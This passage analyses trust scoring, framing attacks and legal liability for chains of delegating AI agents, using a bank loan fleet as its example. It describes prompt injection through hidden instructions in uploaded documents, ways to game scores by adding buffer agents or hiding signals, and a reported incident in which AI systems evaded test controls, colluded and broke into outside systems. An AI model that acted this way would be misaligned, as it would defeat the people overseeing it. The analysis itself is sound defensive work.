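Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, goes furthest in making new identities worthless. In TrustChain, agents keep signed records of their dealings with one another, and Iftode's draft standard turns those records into trust scores. A few well-known identities, called seeds, have full trust. Any identity with no chain of dealings leading back to a seed scores zero. An agent can replace its cryptographic key and keep its history only if both the old and new keys sign the change. An agent with a bad record could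 abandon its history and start over with a new key, but that key would start at zero. An honest newcomer also starts at zero and stays there until a trusted agent risks dealing with it.

### Putting another agent in between

If a penalty reaches only the agent that directly called the misbehaving one, an orchestrator's owner can protect the orchestrator by adding a buffer agent that only forwards tasks. When a worker below the buffer tries to use a forbidden tool, the buffer loses 3 points and the orchestrator loses none. The owner replaces the buffer once its score is too low to be useful.

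The penalty could instead apply to every agent up the chain, either in full or shrinking at each step. The table shows how many points the orchestrator loses for each forbidden-tool signal under four rules. The brackets show which signal would block the orchestrator if trust did not recover.

| Rule | No buffer | One buffer | Two buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge one step up | 3 (12th) | 0 (never) | 0 (never) |
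| Charge every step in full | 3 (12th) | 3 (12th) | 3 (12th) |
| Halve the charge at each step | 3 (12th) | 1.5 (24th) | 0.75 (47th) |
| Halve it, but charge at least 1 | 3 (12th) | 1.5 (24th) | 1 (36th) |

Halving makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, since an owner can always add another buffer. A minimum penalty limits how much adding buffers helps. KYA already uses a schedule of this kind when a copied agent inherits risk, with a minimum of 1 point for distant generations.

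Applying the full penalty at every step makes buffers useless, but it heavily penalizes honest orchestrators at the top of large systems. Suppose one orchestrator directs five others, each of which has ten workers, and each worker causes one false alarm a week. At three points each, these false alarms take 30 points a week from each middle orchestrator and 150 from the one at the top. If the top orchestrator's penalty were halved, it would still lose 75.

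A bank could instead count a step only when work passes to an agent with a different owner. A buffer owned by the orchestrator's company would then not reduce the charge, but passing work to an independent supplier still could. The bank would need reliable ownership records, and a company could still get around the rule by setting up a separate firm to own its buffers.

Buffers are less of a problem when the penalty is money and each delegator is liable for the whole task, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. If a buffer had no money to pay the penalty, the orchestrator using it would bear the loss.

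KYA's static score also discourages buffers slightly, because a longer delegation chain adds points. But a buffer with few powers of its own may fall into a lower risk bucket than the worker behind it, which would reduce the orchestrator's delegation premium. The net effect depends on point values that Quadri doesn't publish.

### Framing an orchestrator

An attacker who can't steal anything from the bank may still be able to stop it from working. A hostile applicant could upload documents with hidden instructions telling the Risk Review Agent to use a forbidden tool. The software would refuse every call, so no data would leave the bank, but twelve attempts would put the Triage Agent in the blocked bucket.

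The attacker may not need to fool an agent, because Veldt Labs' sample code deducts a point for each incoming attack. Six hostile documents would bring the Document Verification Agent below the 45-point threshold, even if it ignored all the hidden instructions. If the bank copied these deductions to the orchestrator, the Triage Agent would fall below the threshold too.

The bank has some reason to watch an agent that receives many attacks, since a later one may succeed. But an alert would warn its staff without taking a permission away from the agent. The bank could also record the attack against the applicant who uploaded the document. KYA scores human users with the same kind of counter it uses for agents, so it could hold this record if the bank registered applicants as users.

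Another remedy is to limit how many points an orchestrator can lose because of one source. If documents from one applicant could deduct at most 3 points a day, an attacker would need twelve applicants to block the Triage Agent in a day. Loan applicants have to prove who they are, so twelve false identities would be fairly expensive. The limit would help much less on a public website where anyone can open an account. Once an applicant reaches the limit, later attempts that day deduct nothing, so the bank should set aside all documents from that applicant after the first signal.

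Suppliers can frame orchestrators as well. Suppose a vendor provides the Risk Review Agent and sells an orchestrator that competes with the Triage Agent. The vendor could make the Risk Review Agent try to use a forbidden tool twelve times. If KYA deducted points only from the Triage Agent, the vendor's agent would keep its score of 50. Deducting points from both agents would penalize the vendor too.

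Tomašev and colleagues describe "reputation sabotage", in which a delegator assigns genuine tasks to a competitor's agent and falsely reports that it failed. They also propose a safeguard that could make such false reports more harmful. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system would immediately cancel permissions along the whole delegation chain. This would contain a real attack quickly, but it would also let anyone who can cause a sudden drop shut down every agent on the chain. The paper also suggests damping, which makes reputation change more slowly. This gives staff time to notice a false accusation, but it also gives a compromised agent more time to do damage.

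Framing could also affect many companies at once. KYA's design lets the vendor send customers signed recommendations to change their scoring weights. Quadri acknowledges that someone who stole the signing key could recommend excessive penalties, but not penalties lighter than the platform's defaults. The main protection is that a customer's staff must approve each recommendation, unless the customer has chosen to accept that kind automatically.

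### How false alarms add up

KYA's counter subtracts points for each signal, however many tasks went well. Suppose an orchestrator delegates 1,000 tasks a day and 0.5% of them trigger a false forbidden-tool alarm:

1,000 × 0.005 × 3 = 15 points a day

Without recovery, the counter falls from 50 to 35 on the first day, 20 on the second and 5 on the third. The orchestrator is marked risky on the first day and blocked on the third, though its sub-agents have done nothing wrong. Some detectors are much less accurate. At the 3.5% false-alarm rate that Liang and colleagues measured for T-Guard, the twelfth false alarm would come after about 343 tasks, so the orchestrator would be blocked on the first day.

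To balance the deductions on average, trust would have to recover by 15 points a day, or 0.625 points an hour. Even that is not quite enough if recovery stops at 50, because quiet days could not raise the counter above 50 to make up for days with more alarms than usual. If the alarms came at random, the orchestrator would still be blocked after about a month on average, so recovery has to be faster than the average loss.

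Recovery could also be proportional, with a fixed share of the lost points returning each day. The counter then settles where recovery equals the daily loss. For the average score to stay at 40 or above, where KYA counts an agent as neutral, half the lost points would have to return every 11 hours. If half took 30 days to return, as in Palo Alto Networks' scoring of employees, an orchestrator could delegate only about 54 tasks a day before false alarms pushed its average score below 15.

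A recovery rate that suits one orchestrator can be badly wrong for another. The table applies the 15-point daily recovery to three of them.

| Orchestrator | Signals a day | Points deducted a day | Result | Signals per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks a day, real misbehaviour | 4 | 12 | Recovers fully every day | 40 |
| 1,000 tasks a day, false alarms only | 5 | 15 | Breaks even on average | 0.5 |
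| 10,000 tasks a day, false alarms only | 50 | 150 | Blocked in about 6 hours | 0.5 |

The busiest orchestrator loses its trust, while the worst one keeps it. A score based on signals per task, shown in the last column, ranks them correctly. A bank could investigate when there are far more signals than false alarms would explain. For 1,000 tasks a day, it might investigate at 13 signals, which false alarms alone would reach on about one day in 500.

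That limit would miss a few serious incidents. Three real data leaks on an ordinary day would bring the total to only eight signals. The bank should keep a fixed penalty for each serious signal, such as a leak, and use rates for common signals that are often false.

An orchestrator's owner can also dilute a rate with easy work. Four signals in 100 difficult tasks is a rate of 4%, but adding 700 trivial tasks brings it down to 0.5%. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could similarly build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Separate rates for each kind of task would prevent this, but each rate would depend on fewer tasks and take longer to become reliable.

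KYA has one feature that resembles a rate, an alert to operators when signals in the past minute greatly exceed the average over the past hour. Because the alert compares an agent's signals with its own recent average rather than with the number of tasks it delegated, a sudden rush of ordinary work could set it off, while a steady 40% misbehaviour rate would not.

KYA's customers can't lower its default deductions. A bank with an unreliable detector therefore couldn't make the detector's signals count for less, and would have to improve the detector if it wanted to keep the simple counter. The restriction prevents customers from carelessly weakening the penalties, but it also prevents them from correcting penalties that are too large.

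### Hiding signals and avoiding useful sub-agents

If each recorded signal takes 3 points off an orchestrator's score, the easiest way to protect the score is to record fewer signals. The people who run the orchestrator usually control the detectors and can switch some of them off. Iftode's draft, for example, lets an operator record only tool calls and errors, leaving out configuration changes and human interventions, or switch off individual kinds of event.

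Evidence that people react this way to reputation systems comes from outside AI, and most of it is anecdotal. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay seller who sent a cheque to a buyer who had a problem with a purchase. The cheque was for more than the price of the item, and the seller asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. They also report that eBay's founder urged users to give negative feedback when it was justified, apparently because users feared retaliation from the other party. A department at the bank could likewise be tempted to withhold a negative report if it relied on an orchestrator whose score was close to a threshold.

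Tamper-evident logs can't help with events that nobody recorded. Iftode's draft therefore recommends recording events in the software that carries an agent's messages, so that the agent's developers don't have to cooperate. It also recommends a contract that specifies which events the log must cover, so that a gap in the log is itself a breach.

When two agents keep separate records, an auditor can compare them. If the Risk Review Agent's log shows 1,000 tasks from the Triage Agent and the Triage Agent's log shows 900, 100 are missing from the Triage Agent's log. The comparison is much weaker if the same department controls both logs.

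The penalty for hiding a signal has to be larger than the penalty for reporting it. Suppose the penalty for reporting is 3 points and audits find one in ten hidden signals. The penalty for hiding a signal must then be more than 30 points, or hiding signals will be no worse for an agent on average than reporting them. That is severe for an agent that failed to report a signal only because a network failure stopped the detector from working. More audits would allow a smaller penalty. If they found half the hidden signals, a penalty above 6 points would be enough.

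Operators can also reduce signals by running fewer checks. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to reduce checks too, because agents that skip expensive safety checks can offer faster and cheaper service. They propose compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. Everyone then pays for those checks, even operators whose agents would have been safe without them.

Penalties can also discourage useful delegation. Suppose a general-purpose sub-agent detects 80% of forged payslips and triggers an alarm in 0.5% of tasks, while a specialist detects 95% and triggers an alarm in 1%. The expected deduction is 0.015 points per task for the generalist and 0.03 for the specialist. An engineer who wanted to protect the orchestrator's score would choose the generalist, although it misses four times as many forgeries. Because KYA's signals only lower trust, the extra forgeries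 the specialist catches would not raise the orchestrator's score, and the safest way to protect that score would be to delegate nothing.

Giving credit for good results would help, but owners could collect it by adding easy tasks. A bank could waive deductions for a new sub-agent's first 50 tasks so that orchestrators would be willing to try it, much as the observation gate delays the delegation premium. But an agent that keeps changing its name could use the waiver repeatedly. Testing new sub-agents on old loan files is safer, but the bank would have to pay for work that processes no new loans, and it would learn little about how the sub-agents handle unfamiliar attacks.

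### Systems that penalise sponsors

Some online communities admit new members only by invitation and keep a tree that shows who invited whom. Moderators can use the tree to find careless inviters, such as a member who invited several spammers. Douceur's argument about vouching still applies, though, because one dishonest member can invite fake accounts that invite more fakes. A penalty that reaches only the direct inviter would then fall on a disposable account.

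Some cryptocurrency networks penalise sponsors automatically. In a proof-of-stake network, computers called validators confirm transactions, and their operators put coins at risk as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Other people can delegate coins to a validator and share its earnings. In some of these networks, if a validator signs two conflicting records, the network destroys the same percentage of the operator's coins and of the coins delegated to that validator. Someone who divided 1,000 coins equally among ten validators would lose 5 coins if one validator received a 5% penalty.

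In Iftode's draft, if an agent signs two different records for the same position in its history, or signs conflicting agreements, its trust falls to zero and so does the trust of the delegator that authorised it. The draft also divides a delegator's trust equally among its active delegates, so creating more delegates doesn't create more trust. For example, a delegator with a score of 0.8 and four delegates gives each of them 0.2. Each delegation lasts at most 30 days, and delegates can pass work down at most two further levels.

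The fraud rule seems to cover only an agent's direct delegates. If a delegate passed the work to another agent that committed fraud, the delegate would lose its trust but the original delegator apparently would not. The limit on delegation levels restricts the use of intermediaries as buffers against this penalty but doesn't eliminate it.

The rule also applies after a delegator has withdrawn a delegation. This stops a delegator from avoiding the penalty by withdrawing as soon as it discovers fraud, but it also lets an agent frame its former delegator. An agent whose only delegation has been withdrawn already has a trust score of zero, so it could commit fraud to destroy the former delegator's score without losing any trust itself. Counting only fraud committed before the withdrawal would prevent this, if an outside party had confirmed the dates of the records.

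Such a harsh penalty is easier to justify in TrustChain than in KYA because the evidence is much stronger. If two conflicting records carry the same agent's signature, someone with that agent's key signed both, and a rival without the key can't forge them. In KYA, a forbidden-tool signal may only mean that a stranger uploaded a hostile document or an engineer renamed a tool. TrustChain's penalty is also much narrower, since an agent that leaked customer data but kept consistent records would not trigger it.

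It is unclear whether the penalty makes delegators more careful. Iftode reports that two versions of the software together pass more than 900 tests, but these tests only check that the calculations are correct and that the two versions agree, so they don't show how delegators choose their delegates.

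## What does the law say about answering for a delegate?

A trust score binds only the people who agree to use it. A customer whose data leaks from the bank's loan fleet has not agreed to it and can sue, and a court will decide who pays. The court would rely mostly on tort law, which covers harm between parties who may have no contract with each other, and agency law, which covers people who act for others. Judges developed both with human delegates in mind, and the details vary by country and by American state.

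Tort law mainly helps outsiders. In the payslip fraud, the bank loses its own money, so it would have to pursue the applicant or rely on its contract with whoever supplied the agents. A leak is a better test of the law on delegation. If the Risk Review Agent sent customers' files to a stranger and the customers sued the bank, the outcome would depend partly on whether the bank owned the agent or a vendor ran it.

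### Software is not a legal person

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out that in most jurisdictions only a legal person can be liable, which includes people and companies but not programs. Agency law has a similar limit. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Judges often follow the Restatement, a scholarly summary of American agency law, but do not have to. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) adds that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it works as an intermediary.

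None of the bank's four software agents, then, is an agent in the legal sense. In engineering terms, delegation runs from the underwriter through the Triage Agent to the Risk Review Agent, but the only legal persons involved are the underwriter and the bank. Liability has to fall on whoever developed, deployed or used the software.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

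California has since put a similar rule into a statute. Srinivasan (2026) explains that AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute therefore removes one defence but does not specify which of several companies should pay.

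Desai and Riedl oppose treating software agents like human agents. They would use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, for example by limiting what an agent can request from other programs. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt likewise doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. These are good reasons not to rely on penalizing the software, but much weaker reasons to spare the company behind it, because the company can lose money and change the software.

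### Employees and contractors

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a shop clerk, who works as the owner instructs, with an electrician who brings his own tools to fix the lights. The shop is liable for the clerk's negligence but generally not for the electrician's, because the electrician is an independent contractor.

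If the bank owns all four agents, the rule applies to its staff but not to the software. If an engineer carelessly gave the Risk Review Agent access to an outside service, the bank answers for the engineer. But the customers have to show that some employee was negligent. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent leaked the files anyway, the bank is not liable under this rule.

A court could fill this gap by treating the software like an employee. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, lean towards this view, arguing that an AI agent's work becomes more like a service as the agent gains autonomy, so negligence and vicarious liability may suit it better than the law on defective products. The court would then have to decide what counts as careless behaviour by a program, and no accepted standard exists.

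Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability to apply. If a vendor runs the Risk Review Agent, the parties will probably dispute that assumption. An older Restatement lists ten factors that separate employees from contractors, and here they conflict. The vendor is a specialist, supplies its own software and probably charges per credit application, which suggests a contractor. But assessing credit is part of the bank's regular business, and the agent applies the bank's credit policy.

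Control over the details of the work is likely to matter most. The bank would look more like an employer if it could edit the agent's instructions and choose its tools than if it only sent files and received verdicts. This gives a bank a reason not to restrict a vendor's agent closely, even though a safety engineer would advise it, because close restrictions strengthen the argument that the bank should answer for the agent.

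If the vendor is a contractor, customers can sue it but cannot hold the bank vicariously liable under the ordinary rule. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, warns against concluding that outsourcing frees a company from liability. His examples of firms that depend heavily on outsiders include banks that use independent call centres.

### Careless choice and supervision

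A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a delegate. In an example from Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), someone who hires a pizza driver known to drive blindfolded is liable for any car the driver hits. Because this liability rests on the hirer's own fault, the customers would not have to prove that the bank employed the vendor.

When the delegate is a contractor, the principal's liability can depend on the type of harm. A Minnesota decision published by FindLaw quotes section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a principal liable for physical harm caused by failing to take reasonable care to hire a competent contractor. Leaked salary details are not physical harm, so the bank's customers would need another basis for a claim, such as a data-protection statute.

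The same case illustrates how far down a chain the duty to check might extend. The trial court found that one farm did not have to ask how a second farm hired its staff or whether a particular worker was qualified. The dispute went on to the state's supreme court, so that ruling was not final. By the trial court's reasoning, though, a bank would have to check its vendor but not every agent that the vendor's agent calls.

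Gabison and Xian treat a person's careless choice of an AI agent as negligent selection. If that agent then picks other agents badly, they consider the claim more likely to be negligent supervision, because the person failed to watch what the agent was doing. Suppose the Triage Agent keeps preferring a risk reviewer from its own model family after the other reviewer has given it good reasons not to. The customers would argue that the bank should have noticed the pattern and stopped it.

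The more harm a delegate could do, the more supervision is reasonable. An AI agent that draws up plans for a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. Likewise, in the loan fleet, overrides and data exports need closer attention than routine searches of the sanctions list.

If the bank built the Risk Review Agent, a court would look at how the bank tested it and what permissions the agent had. Liang and colleagues have reported high success rates for attacks through planted documents, so a bank that never tested for them could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. If a vendor supplied the agent, the court would consider, among other things, what test results the bank asked for and whether it kept sending the agent files after earlier warnings.

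Poor records may not protect the bank. Gabison and Xian warn that if a system is too complex or opaque to explain, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. The customers would then need much less evidence about what went wrong inside the fleet.

### Duties that stay with the bank

The law sometimes lets a company delegate a task but not the liability for doing it badly. Under California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty*, published by Justia, someone with a nondelegable duty is responsible for the care taken by anyone who performs it, including an independent contractor. The company can be liable even if it chose the contractor carefully.

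In a case published by the Washington Courts, Macy's argued that it was not liable for negligent escalator maintenance because an outside firm, Schindler, did the work. The court disagreed because the owner of an escalator owes passengers a high degree of care, and hiring a contractor does not remove that duty.

The UK Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2013, after a pupil was seriously injured in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. It said that vicarious liability has never covered "truly independent contractors", but held that the school authority could still owe the pupil a duty of its own. Such a duty arises when the victim is especially vulnerable or dependent, is in the defendant's care, and has no control over how the defendant does its job. The contractor must also have been negligent in a task central to that care.

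Loan applicants have no control over how the bank handles their files, but they are not in its care the way a child is in a school's care, so a claim against the bank on this basis would probably be difficult. A claim against the hospital in Quadri's other example would be easier, because patients depend on the hospital for their treatment whether it owns the agent that suggests diagnoses or buys it from a vendor.

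Banking regulation comes closer to a non-delegable duty. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in 2023, states that using a third party does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Regulators can therefore hold the bank to the same standard whether it owns the Risk Review Agent or rents it. However, the bank owes this responsibility to the regulators, and the guidance does not itself give customers a right to compensation.

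### Subagents in the Restatement

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A subagent is someone the agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The subagent is also an agent of the principal, so it owes duties to both the principal and the appointing agent. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual authority to do so or the principal has made it appear to have that authority.

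This resembles KYA's rule that an orchestrator answers for its sub-agents, but it applies to fewer links than the software diagram suggests. If the bank owns all four programs, nobody has appointed a subagent. If a vendor runs only the Risk Review Agent, there is still no subagent, because the bank hired the vendor directly. It makes no legal difference that the Triage Agent sent the request.

A subagent is involved only when one company passes the bank's work to another. Suppose Vendor A runs the loan fleet for the bank and gets the Risk Review Agent from Vendor B. If the bank has enough control over both vendors for the relationships to count as agency, A is responsible to the bank for a leak by B. Section 3.15 does not require the bank to show that A chose B carelessly. The section makes A responsible to the bank, as its principal, but not to the bank's customers.

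Authority could be harder to establish. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document and says only that it must reach another city by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority, because an agent has it when they reasonably believe that the principal would approve.

The bank's instruction to clear a backlog of loans by month's end was similarly vague. A human clerk could hardly have believed it allowed lending to forty people without checking their incomes. The Triage Agent has no belief for a court to examine, so the court would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction and permissions. If Vendor A's software picked Vendor B from an online marketplace, the court would instead ask whether the bank had allowed A to bring in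 other companies.

### When several companies contribute to one harm

Gabison and Xian give an example of a longer chain of delegation. A customer pays a delivery company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's AI system hires a carrier's system for the flight and a drone company's system for the last stretch. The drone drops the package on a passer-by, who sues all three companies and the customer.

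Gabison and Xian leave the outcome open, but the rules above suggest a rough order of liability. The customer controlled almost nothing and is the least likely to pay. The drone company is the most obvious defendant. The delivery company's position depends on how much control it had over the drone company and how carefully it chose that company. Because the victim suffered a physical injury, she has more legal options than someone whose bank details leaked.

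One of those options is product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. American courts decide case by case whether software counts as a product or a service. Some scholars would make AI providers strictly liable, arguing that users can neither find nor fix a model's defects. Providers reply that they cannot predict how customers will use their agents.

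If agents from several companies contributed to the harm, a court could divide the damages according to each company's contribution. Gabison and Xian say courts dislike doing this because the shares are hard to estimate. Current models still struggle to find the faulty step in a long agent run, so software is unlikely to make the estimates much easier soon. When courts can't separate the causes, they apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant.

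Suppose a leak costs the bank's customers $90,000, and the bank and two vendors are all liable. The customers could collect the whole sum from the bank, which would then have to recover the vendors' shares. If one vendor had gone bankrupt, its share would fall on the other defendants instead of the customers. Gabison and Xian also think that if multi-agent systems harm outsiders often enough, courts may come to treat them as a dangerous activity, with strict liability.

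*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests avoiding the problem of dividing liability into shares by creating structures for groups of AI agents like those that make a firm liable as a whole. It also proposes tying the cryptographic identity of each agent, including agents created by other agents, to the verified legal identity of its owner.

The analogy adds little when the bank owns every agent, because there is already a firm to sue. It is more useful when four banks' agents each make a sensible loan to the same overextended borrower. But those agents share no treasury, directors or registered address, so somebody would have to create an entity that had them. Companies also protect their shareholders, who usually lose no more than they invested. A company set up to hold a fleet of agents could therefore leave victims worse off, unless the law required it to have enough money or insurance.

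### European rules for chains of suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a rule for delegates who pass work on to others. It would apply to the American bank if the bank offered loans to people in the EU. The bank would be the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that handled the data for the bank would be a processor, and a company the vendor brought in would be a sub-processor.

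Article 28 requires the vendor to get the bank's written authorisation before using a sub-processor, and to impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails in those duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the bank under Article 28(4). The customers have a separate claim under Article 82, and each company responsible for the harm can be held liable for all of it. A company that pays can recover the others' shares from them.

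The number of software agents does not matter under these rules. If the vendor's agent passed a file through ten other agents that the vendor also runs, no sub-processor would be involved. But sending the same file to one agent run by another company could breach Article 28. Even if the bank had given general permission for sub-processors, the vendor would have to tell the bank about each new one and give it a chance to object. An orchestrator that picks suppliers while it works would therefore have to choose from a list of companies that have already been through this process.

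The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs and enforces them with fines, so it doesn't itself compensate victims. It treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Its main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys the Risk Review Agent would normally be the deployer. Under Article 25, the bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the high-risk agent, or if it substantially modified the agent and the agent remained high-risk.

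Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Many free and open-source components are exempt. The EU has postponed the duties for credit-scoring systems until 2 December 2027. Srinivasan points to a gap in this arrangement when an agent behaves in ways nobody considered in the original design. For example, if the Triage Agent chooses a new sub-agent during a task, the two suppliers may have no agreement.

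The revised EU Product Liability Directive provides compensation for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm, that does not reduce the maker's liability.

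These rules suit the hospital fleet much better than the loan fleet. A patient injured by a defective diagnosis agent could claim against the makers of the agent and of the whole system. A hospital that built the system for its own use could also count as a maker. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, chiefly injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves, so most of the bank's customers would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

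### Blaming the nearest person

A negligence claim requires someone whose conduct fell short. Software cannot be negligent in law, so the blame can easily fall on the nearest human. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

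One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious errors, but automation had also left pilots with less practice at manual flying and little time to understand the problem.

The bank's underwriter is in a similar position. Employees remain personally liable for their own wrongs even when their employer is liable too, so the customers could sue the underwriter. If the underwriter had clicked "approve" on a summary that left out the leak, the click would look like a human decision in the log. A fair inquiry would examine whether the underwriter had the information, time and authority to stop the agents. The AI Act similarly requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary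 competence, training and authority.

People blamed for a machine's error sometimes deserve it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Gabison and Xian analyse as a delegation chain, two New York lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge penalised the lawyers and their firm, while OpenAI bore no responsibility. Unlike a person in a moral crumple zone, the lawyers had enough control to prevent the error, because they could have looked up the cases before filing. They also kept defending the cases after the court had asked questions.

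### The debate in late 2026

These gaps matter more in the United States because the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue, and members of Congress are drafting bills.

Two articles on the legal website Just Security argue that the law needs to change. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that AI companies should answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) argues that the most important gaps in the law concern the liability of model developers. In the loan fleet, the developer of the underlying model is furthest from the customers. The bank and its vendors could blame the model,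 and the developer could blame how they used it, since they chose the tools and permissions.

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, is less worried. He thinks tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, because AI creates distinctive problems only in complex systems and in those that benefit third parties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Even on this view, a chain of agents from several companies is probably complex enough to be a hard case. Srinivasan would start with the evidence, and urges policymakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make agents' actions traceable.

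Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, also thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make. In his view, the harder questions come when delegation turns into loss of control. He describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI systems undergoing cybersecurity tests evaded their controls, worked together through unauthorised channels and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

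The employment rule is difficult to apply to loss of control. Under the Restatement, an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's independent course of conduct if the employee did not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. If courts treated software as an employee, a developer could argue that an agent that broke out of a test was no longer working for the developer. The argument would be weaker if the agent broke out to complete the test, since it would still have been pursuing its assigned goal. But a court would need some way to establish the agent's purpose, and the defence could be strongest when the developer had lost the most control.

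In California, AB 316 would probably block this argument, because the argument amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously. Negligent supervision claims also avoid the problem, since they concern what the developer did to prevent a breakout rather than what the agent was trying to do.

### What a trust score or log could prove

In a lawsuit over the leak, the bank's records would be evidence about what the bank and its vendors knew and did. Gabison and Xian suggest that tracing an agent's actions can help establish whether reasonable care was taken.

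| Record | What it could help prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each handover | Which company's agent received the files, and from whom | Whether that company should have acted differently |
| Signed permission | What the bank allowed the vendor's agent to do | Whether it was careless to allow it |
| Full input | That hidden instructions reached the agent | Whether a better agent would have ignored them |
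| Low trust score before the leak | That the bank had some warning | Whether the earlier signals came from the same fault |
| High trust score before the leak | That the software had recorded little recent misbehaviour | Whether the detectors were working |

All of this assumes that the log is genuine, and the other side could challenge a log that the bank is able to rewrite.

A low score helps the customers most if it came before the harm. Suppose the Risk Review Agent's forbidden-tool attempts on Monday put the Triage Agent in the risky bucket. The bank changes nothing, and on Wednesday the Risk Review Agent leaks the files through another tool. The customers could use the score to argue that the bank knew about the danger and failed to supervise its agents. A bank that keeps scores therefore needs someone to act on them.

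A high score would help the bank much less, because a score that has never moved from its starting value may mean only that nobody has been watching. The Triage Agent's static risk score of 61 points could show that the bank's own software had recommended a closer review, but without calibration an expert witness could not convert it into a probability of harm.

A deduction made after the leak proves very little about fault, because KYA makes it automatically. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence may also keep some of this evidence out. Under the rule, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence if the measure would have made the harm less likely. This would probably cover a decision to withdraw the agent's permissions after the leak. It is less clear that the rule covers the deduction itself, which records a judgement about the agent and prevents nothing until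 other software or a person uses it.

Keeping no records is a poor way to avoid these risks. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company cannot disclose a log it never made. But the court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A missing log could help the victim show that difficulty and leave the company with less evidence to rebut the presumption.
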